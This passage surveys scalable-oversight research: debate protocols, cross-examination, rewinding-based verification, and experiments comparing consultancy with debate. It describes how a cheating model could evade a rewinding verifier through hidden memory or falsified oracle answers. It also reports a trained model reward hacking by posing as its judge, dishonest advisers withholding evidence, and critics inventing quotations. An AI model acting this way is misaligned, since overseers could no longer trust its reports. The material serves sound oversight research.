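But Bob can give the same answer when Alice is honest. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, Bob can say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, so Alice can win very little by challenging one. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the obfuscated one, so it rejects both arguments.

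Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, whatever the size of ε. An argument that depends on all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, changes, each has a one-in-ten chance of changing, but the conclusion is certain to change. An argument that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do, is more stable. Overturning its conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

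The overseer needs the protocol to be complete and sound, and it is both under certain conditions. It is complete if Alice can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. An honest Alice then earns a positive average reward whatever Bob does. Soundness doesn't require stability. For any strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps the rewards for false answers close to zero on average, and the amount of computing he needs depends on how much Alice uses. But the paper's upper limit on that amount includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

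An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the definition above comes from the revised version of July 2026.

Only completeness depends on stability, so Buhl and colleagues describe the result of an unstable argument as no answer rather than a false one. That is a reasonable way to fail, but a reviewer who often gets no answer will be tempted to stop using the protocol. Barnes, replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), said that it did not solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. In Barnes's view, a judge could always reject every suspicious argument, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones among them. Barnes also objected that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof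 that needs every step. This objection applied to the older definition of stability, but the new one doesn't help such arguments much. If a conclusion needs all of its subclaims, ρ equals their number, and the protocol has little advantage over picking a subclaim at random.

Stable arguments exist when a conclusion has enough independent evidence behind it, but the overseer then has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Eight pipe trials that all used the same faulty instrument provide little more evidence than one trial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be fragile, and using debate for empirical ones.

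### Whether the reply holds up

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then dispute a subclaim or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If that objection is correct, Alice loses.

One example is a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will find an error at least a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and a random pick might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding that error. Bob should then object that the argument is too sensitive.

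If the debate continues through three such levels, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of leading the judge to a false statement. Running the debate 191 times, with one human judgment each time, would therefore catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Checking everything at the lowest level could take 99³ judgments, or about 970,000.

Bob doesn't need to know where the errors are, because a formula based on Alice's answers determines how often to pick each subclaim. The protocol is therefore a kind of random spot check, with an opponent to make sure that a spot check can test the argument. The condition is closely related to the robustness that Chen, Kalai and Xi require. For example, if a conclusion survives errors in any 5% of its subclaims, ρ is at most about 20.

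The new protocol is also guaranteed to work for each individual question rather than on average, and an honest debater can follow the same strategy whatever the opponent does. But Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better unless it assumes something about how human judgments relate to one another. Without such an assumption, if the most stable argument for a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to find a flaw reliably. Better rules alone therefore can't make fragile arguments checkable with few queries. Nobody has established how many of the arguments that overseers care about are stable.

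By these standards, the pipe report's evidence is rather fragile. Five of the eight trials were favourable, so if the engineer requires a majority, an error in any one of those five would change the result. With seven favourable trials, it would take three errors to change it.

The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate had poor results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, with larger models as the final judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the smallest prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

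Guan and Hou argue that the theory's incentives don't automatically produce a signal that models can learn from, but they say their results don't refute the theory. The results are compatible with their argument, but small models and noisy judge verdicts could also explain them. The debates were shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

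Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a theoretical reason to expect problems when models are trained through debate. They study debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In some of the cases they construct, two opponents can never learn the right answers, although two cooperating models would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. So even when an honest strategy would win, competing debaters may never learn it.

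Mistaken verdicts make learning harder still. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues found problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels may add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst-case results, and real tasks may be easier, but the results suggest that a judge who is right most of the time may not be accurate enough to train honest debaters.

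## Cross-examination and rewinding

An honest debater can refute a false statement only if the statement keeps one meaning. Suppose Alice argues that the pipe coating is durable, and that a durable coating will protect the pipes for their working life. If "durable" means that the coating stayed on through a six-week trial, the first step is true and the second is false. If it means that a coating lasts for decades, the second step is true and the first is false. No meaning makes both steps true, but Alice can wait to see which step Bob attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that step true.

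Barnes and colleagues repeatedly encountered this trick in physics debates between people. One was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase.

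The honest debater could try explaining this to the judge, but the explanation often failed because it was hard to follow and each argument was limited to 250 characters. A judge can't simply penalize ambiguity either, since an honest debater will also be ambiguous at that length.

### Asking an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice that has not heard the objection. Bob picks one of Alice's earlier statements and writes a question of up to 200 characters. The system restores a copy of Alice from just after that statement, and the copy replies in up to 200 characters. Bob can then quote the exchange to the judge.

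In the coating debate, Bob might ask, "Does 'durable' mean lasting six weeks or lasting decades?" The copy doesn't know which step Bob plans to attack. If it answers, "Six weeks, as in the trials," Bob attacks the second step, and Alice can't switch to decades without contradicting a quotation in front of the judge. If it answers, "Decades," Bob attacks the first step. If it answers that the question is badly framed, Bob can quote that too, and Alice will find it harder to base an argument on a word that the copy would not define.

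Even in the prime-counting game, a debater can use an ambiguous word to defend a false count. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the debater gets five by counting 5 in both halves of the range. When the opponent asks for a definition, the copy answers that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits that definition, so the opponent knows to attack the count for the upper half.

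Alice could vary her answer between copies of the question, but each copy of Alice answers without knowing what the others said. If each is equally likely to choose six weeks or decades, ten copies will all agree only about once in 512 attempts, so Bob can almost certainly show a contradiction. If all the copies agree, Bob knows which step is false. A single Alice who remembered her earlier answers could easily repeat the first one, and would also know what Bob was looking for.

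Copies may still agree on a false story. A model that always picks its most probable next word will always give the same answer to the same question. Bob then has to ask different questions about the same fact. If Alice claims to have corrected an error in one of the trials, Bob can ask one copy for the original figure, another for the corrected figure and a third for the size of the correction. Copies that read these numbers from a record will agree, but copies that invent them have to make the arithmetic work without consulting one another.

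The rule also creates a risk for honest debaters, because Bob may question Alice roughly ten times and show the judge only one answer. If an honest Alice words 5% of her answers carelessly, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will be careless. The judge should therefore see all the answers, or at least know how many there were.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but gave no accuracy figures. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they proposed substitutes. In one, each side has two people, one of whom leaves the room in order to answer later without knowing how the debate went. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. They also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

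### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from the class PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. NEXP covers problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, provided a computer could check a solution by working through all of it.

Suppose a building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and a short rule determines which ones adjoin. Alice claims that someone could paint every room red, green or blue so that no two adjoining rooms are the same colour. Nobody could write out or read such a colouring.

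Suppose no such colouring exists. Alice can still answer a few questions about it, calling one room "red" and the room next door "blue". With cross-examination, Bob puts these questions to separate copies of Alice. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so each answer can depend only on the room. Alice's answers therefore form a complete colouring fixed in advance, even though nobody wrote it down. Every complete colouring has a clash somewhere, and Bob only needs to show the judge the two rooms that clash.

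Bob has to find that clash among 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, which no real model could do. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows. The result is therefore better evidence that isolated copies make a debater commit to an answer than it is that real debates can settle problems this large.

### One model writes and another points

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even if the dishonest one has an unlimited amount. In the simplest protocol, one debater, Alice, carries out a task and writes down every step. The other, Bob, names one step he claims is wrong. The verifier reads that step and the earlier ones it depends on, and accepts Alice's answer if the step is correct.

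For a task with T steps, each honest debater does about as much work as carrying out the task once would take, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. The verifier's work depends on the length of a single question to a person and on the logarithm of T. The verifier needs at most one human judgment, however long the task is.

In the pipe case, suppose the agent follows a written plan with 30,000 steps. A second model reruns the plan, which roughly doubles the computation, but the engineer checks only one step instead of 30,000. Unlike a spot check, this works even if only one step is wrong and the whole result depends on it.

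The record is complete, but a model still chooses where the verifier looks. If Alice's record contains one false step and Bob points to a sound one, the verifier finds nothing wrong and accepts. Two models that share a blind spot could fail in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose no human check once the trained models are in use. Users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob reports a flaw.

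The protocol also requires a record that people could check in full if they had enough time. This rules out obfuscated arguments and AI systems that reach correct answers by methods nobody can follow. Both models must predict human judgments very accurately, since they use those predictions while carrying out the task.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another version in which Alice estimates how likely a person is to give each judgment. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, several people judge the study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

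Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long task. The protocol therefore assumes that if no judgment's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K². If a task is so sensitive that K grows in proportion to its length, the protocol doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

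The constants are also large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human judgments on the disputed step. The proof isn't optimized to reduce this number, and a practical version would presumably tolerate larger errors and need far fewer judgments. But the theorem's "constant" number of judgments doesn't mean a small panel would be enough.

### Why human judgment complicates the proofs

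A theorem from 1992 shows that a single untrusted prover, with no second debater, can convince a weak verifier of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. But the proof requires the whole computation in a form that the verifier can turn into algebra.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but x and y can also be other numbers, such as 5 or 12. The verifier tests the prover at random numbers from this larger range because two different low-degree formulas disagree at nearly all of them.

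Human judgment has no such formula. An engineer can say whether a trial was sound given that the coating peeled, or given that it didn't, but not given that "the coating peeled" has the value 12. When a computation consults an oracle such as a person, this method of proof fails, and for some oracles the theorem itself is false.

A proof "relativizes" if it still works no matter which oracle the computation consults. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. That seems right when the final authority is a person's opinion or a search of the web. Relativizing matters less when a program can check everything, as with a formal mathematical proof.

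Debate relativizes because the judge eventually answers an ordinary question about one step. But it needs an opponent who is willing and able to find the right step. A single prover can work without an opponent only for some computations, such as the robust ones that Chen and colleagues study.

### Rewinding one untrusted model

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, also use no opponent. They rely on rewinding, which is possible with an AI model but not with a human expert. Someone who runs the model can save its complete state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, so the model answers each question as if it were the first.

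Suppose the engineer writes a program that goes through 10,000 inspection records, asks an oracle whether the coating held in each case, and reports whether it held in most of them. A model runs the program and claims that the answer is yes. A simplified version of the protocol has four steps:

1. The model records every value in the computation, including the answers it says the oracle gave. It then expands the record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in a substantial share of their positions.
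2. The engineer's software saves the model's state, and restores it before each question about the encoded record.
3. The software asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. It uses them to test whether the record describes a run of the right program that ends in the claimed output.
4. The software picks some of the program's oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers with the model's help, and puts the same questions to the oracle. The engineer accepts the output only if every check passes.

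A small example shows why the first step helps. The code adds a third digit to a record of two binary digits. The third digit is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, so the four possible records become 000, 011, 101 and 110. Changing one digit of the original record now changes two of the three positions, so checking one position at random is more likely to find the change. The codes Guan and colleagues use do something similar for very long records.

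Restoring the state prevents the model from making up the record as it goes along, choosing each reply to fit the ones before it, as Alice did with the coloured rooms, because the saved state determines the reply to every possible question. The model therefore never has to send the record, and it doesn't need the cryptographic commitment that Chen and colleagues use to stop a prover from changing its record.

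The encoding makes it likely that the software will detect even one step that doesn't follow from the program. The software does not detect a false oracle answer, because the rest of the record can follow correctly from that answer. The protocol relies on the random questions in the fourth step and on robustness to deal with false answers. If the computation is ε-robust, its output can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the oracle answers are false.

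Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes and that a cheating model, even with unlimited computing power, passes a single run at most a third of the time. Three runs reduce that limit to one in 27. At ε = 5%, each run requires 36 questions to the oracle, so three runs require 108.

After the verifier reads the program once, its remaining work depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, and barely on how long the program takes to run. The honest model's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

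This protocol, like Chen and colleagues', assumes a consistent oracle. If the oracle is a person whose answer differs from the recorded one 1% of the time, an honest model will pass all 108 checks only about a third of the time.

Rewinding is closely related to questioning isolated copies. Guan and colleagues show that any proof that uses isolated provers also works with one prover that the verifier can rewind, and is just as sound. Converting in the other direction greatly weakens the guarantee. If a rewinding protocol asks 100 questions and catches a liar at least two-thirds of the time, their conversion to two isolated provers guarantees only a 0.67% chance of catching the liar. This is because one prover answers every question and the verifier uses the second to check just one of those answers.

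A guarantee that doesn't rely on cryptography is also more appealing because, as Guan and colleagues point out, AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Another preprint that month used the result to give a faster algorithm for a problem that underlies elliptic-curve cryptography. These results don't break the hash trees in Chen and colleagues' protocol.

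### An experiment with up to 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how many resources their protocol needs. Their oracle was the same kind of six-pixel judge as in the first debate experiment. Each circuit ran the judge on many random six-pixel views of one image. The judge classified each view as a particular digit or not, and the circuit output whether most answers were yes.

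The experiments used 50 images and increased the number of views from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The chance of accepting a false output was set below about one in a trillion. The table compares the verifier's and prover's running times with the time to evaluate the circuit directly. All figures are medians.

| Oracle questions in the circuit | Oracle questions the verifier asks | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct evaluation | Prover's time, as a multiple of direct evaluation |
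|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4.0 | 65 |
| About 17 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

So the verifier asked roughly 76 questions, whether the circuit contained hundreds of oracle questions or millions. The protocol saved time only when the circuit contained more than about seven million. For smaller circuits, its other checks took longer than the whole computation.

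The break-even point would come much earlier with a slow oracle. The researchers had computed the judge's answers in advance, so each one took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. If a person took one minute per answer, 76 answers would take about an hour and a quarter, and the time for the other checks would hardly matter. The number of questions is therefore a better guide to real oversight than the running times.

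Even that number depends on how robust these circuits were. Changing up to about 30% of the answers would not have changed the typical circuit's output. For the same certainty, the verifier would need 555 questions if the circuit were 5% robust and 2,828 if it were 1% robust. The researchers also kept only images whose smallest circuit was at least 12.5% robust.

The task was also too simple to need a prover because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a program does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, and these circuits did neither. The reported runs used honest provers, so they measured how much work the protocol requires. The evidence that it catches cheating comes from the proof.

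A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system, on an ordinary computation without an oracle. The rewindable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, partly because it needed no cryptographic commitment.

### When the guarantee does not apply

The guarantee fails if a cheating model has any memory that the verifier does not rewind. If a language model only reads and writes text, the verifier may be able to restore an earlier state just by deleting the later messages. An AI agent may also have files, a browser session or other agents that it can message. It could write "first room: red" in a file and read the note before answering about the room next door. A clock might help it cheat, because the time could indicate how many questions had come before. The saved state must also include the source of any random choices.

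An engineer can meet these conditions by running the agent in a virtual machine, cutting off its network access and restoring the whole machine each time. An engineer who uses a model on a company's servers has to trust the company to do this. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring add no overhead, but a real system has to copy the model's state, and their protocol restores that state before every query.

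The overseer must also be able to write the task as a circuit, which is a fixed diagram of logical operations and oracle questions. The pipe agent isn't following a written program, so no such diagram exists for its task. One could write the agent's neural network as a circuit, since it's a very long calculation, but a proof about that circuit would show only that the network produced the report, which could still be false.

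Preparing a circuit takes about as much work as reading the whole circuit, so preparing one makes sense mainly when the overseer will use it many times. It would suit a fixed checklist applied to thousands of inspection records, but not a single investigation.

Robustness may be the hardest condition to confirm. In the digit experiment, the researchers knew how robust each circuit was because they already had every answer, but an overseer who had every answer wouldn't need the protocol. If the overseer assumes that a computation is 30% robust, 76 questions seem ample. But if it is only 1% robust, a model could get a false output accepted by falsifying slightly more than 1% of the answers, and 76 random questions would miss all of them about 47% of the time. The overseer can't confirm robustness from the model's own tally, since a model that falsifies answers can also make the result look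 less close than it was.

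## How well judges do with one adviser and with two debaters

Rewinding requires a task that somebody can write out as a circuit, and few people who review AI work have such a task. They usually have a model's answer and can question the model about it, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, puts them in the position of the judge in consultancy. For example, the engineer can ask the pipe agent whether any trials went badly, but the agent decides what to show in reply.

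Michael and colleagues measured how well judges do with one adviser, and how much better they do when a second adviser argues the other side.

### Questions about stories the judge had not read

Judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories by choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Most people who had 45 seconds with the text got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. Each question needed more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation would rarely settle it. Judges could hardly ever guess the answer from general knowledge, and in 91% of cases they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

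The two debaters had read the story, and each could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to continue. A consultant worked alone with twice the character limits, so a round could contain as much argument and evidence as a round of debate.

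A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who takes no extra rounds scores −1 for saying 50%, while saying 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. This scoring rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when they would learn little from another round.

Nineteen people took part, including twelve members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Because a few questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers, Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%.

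By the end, a judge had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate. Consultants quoted 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together, and consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. Yet judges scored worse in consultancy, averaging −1.24 compared with −0.89 in debate. In consultancy, they would have done better to say 50% and stop immediately.

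Dishonest consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the judges' mistakes and found that in 52% of those made in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but a judge who hasn't read the story has to guess what to ask for, and the consultant still chooses which passage to quote in reply. Being able to question the consultant did not make up for the consultant's control of the evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage without waiting for the judge to ask.

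Debate had other weaknesses. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just won. Requiring the judge to wait one more round would easily deal with that last problem.

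Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer mistakes when arguing the honest side, and more skilled consultants to be better at hiding evidence. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the error percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each arm. The comparison was also a little uneven because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, after the mix of participants had changed.

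The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. It also found little evidence when it debated. The two copies together quoted 127 new characters per round out of a possible 500, and about a third of what they quoted was repetition. A single adviser can look fairly safe if it lies badly, and adding an opponent helps little if the opponent doesn't find the missing passage.

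### Stronger models and other tasks

By the following year, AI debaters had improved. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories and certified quotes of the same kind, with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. For each turn, they generated sixteen arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

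Khan and colleagues also found that judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who only read a finished transcript. In consultancy, where questions should matter most, judges again erred most often because they failed to get key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

Selecting debaters and consultants for persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael cautioned that the AI judge had believed the consultant around 90% of the time. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes it will score 50%, so some of the harm from consultancy came from an unusually gullible judge. Michael reported that in a follow-up with a better calibrated judge, accuracy in debate still rose as the debaters improved.

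*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

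They also tested a consultant that argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to ordinary use. On the reading tasks, the consultant's answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be 88% accurate but would never catch an error. When an opponent argued against the model's chosen answer, judges rejected slightly more of the correct choices and many more of the wrong ones.

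On the reading tasks, Kenton and colleagues also gave some judges the whole article and no adviser. Every AI judge, including the weakest, did better this way than with debate or consultancy. This counts in favour of direct access to the source, but these judges could take in the entire article at once, which the engineer can't do with the agent's saved sources.

### People and models judging scientific claims

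Michael and colleagues' judges began with no strong opinion about the answer, but people who review real work may start with a mistaken one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not heard of, such as supersonic airliners and mirror-image biological molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. Roughly half the judges began with a mistaken general belief, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

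Across five experiments, 507 people recruited online each gave an answer, went through one exchange and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but people became more confident.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks, partly because the debate group started ten points lower. It finished nine points higher, but the percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and a gap of that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were only modestly more accurate than random guessing.

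Combining answers helped more. Carro and colleagues regrouped the individual judgments into small panels and gave more weight to confident members. These panels were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An organisation with three reviewers might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them discuss the debate.

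AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, though only the fall after consultancy was statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the stronger models already knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be talked out of a correct answer.

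*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a possible reason why a single adviser helps human judges so little. When people were unsure of an answer, an AI model persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. People who were already confident of the truth were better at resisting false claims. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a reviewer's confidence is poor protection against being misled.

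### Tricks of presentation

An opponent can supply missing evidence, but the judge still has to weigh it fairly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four rhetorical tricks: anchoring (relying on the extra weight judges give to what they read first), a logical fallacy, technical jargon or sheer length. 369 people who had not read the story each judged one of the 68 resulting debates.

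The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

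The design made the tricks more effective than they might be in practice. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out that an argument was padded or fallacious. The case for debate depends on such replies. The experiment is good evidence that rhetoric affects people who judge debates, but it didn't measure how large the effect would be if the opponent could reply.

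Liu and colleagues found a larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each of the four mysteries, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them. Those two may have been easier.

Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. This gap could also reflect differences between the stories. Still, it fits the reading experiments, where certified quotes gave judges more reliable evidence than the debaters' own accounts.

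### Work the judge can see in full

In many reviews, the reviewer has all the relevant material. A programmer reviewing an AI-written function, for example, has all of the code and needs to know whether it works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers this situation. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, which was free to agree, gave its own opinion, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

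Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models they tested, although one of those gains halved to about 7 points when they simplified the judge's instructions. Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

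For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked for themselves less often when they had a critic. In one pair, judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but 16% to 31% of the time with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, they mostly summarized the disagreement. So a critic who tells the engineer about three missing trials is useful only if the engineer then opens them.

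In another test, Elasky and colleagues kept the critic's opening statement and removed all the later rebuttals. The judges did not do measurably worse, and for the three pairs that benefited from debate, they gave the same verdict as in the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap. For work that the judge can see, one independent critique seems to provide most of the benefit of a debate with much less text.

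Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. But anyone planning such a review can first test the two conditions on work with known faults, by measuring whether the critic finds more faults than the reviewer does alone and whether the reviewer checks what the critic reports.

### When training rewards winning

Nobody had trained those critics to win, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train critics this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in how a grader scores, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI grader in place of human raters. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model judging whether each solution was right. They used the true answers only for measurement.

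Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy began to fall. The model had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver stopped posing as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to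 fall and training should stop.

The critic did not become honest, however. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because only attacks earned reward. In early trials it won almost every exchange by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They admit this limit may prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

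They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. With this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing, but their critics rarely made up objections, so there was less to rebut. With the stronger judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in a reply either. Simple software that checks quotes against the solution could have caught the invented ones without using a turn.

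### Why the results differ, and the comparison nobody has made

The table shows how often judges were right in the experiments that reported accuracy for both arrangements.

| Experiment | Judges | Evidence the judge could see | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | Certified quotes | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as adviser | People | Certified quotes | 80% | 78% |
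| Khan and colleagues | People | Certified quotes | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Certified quotes | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | The arguments only | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | The arguments, plus what it had learned in training | 77% | 79% |

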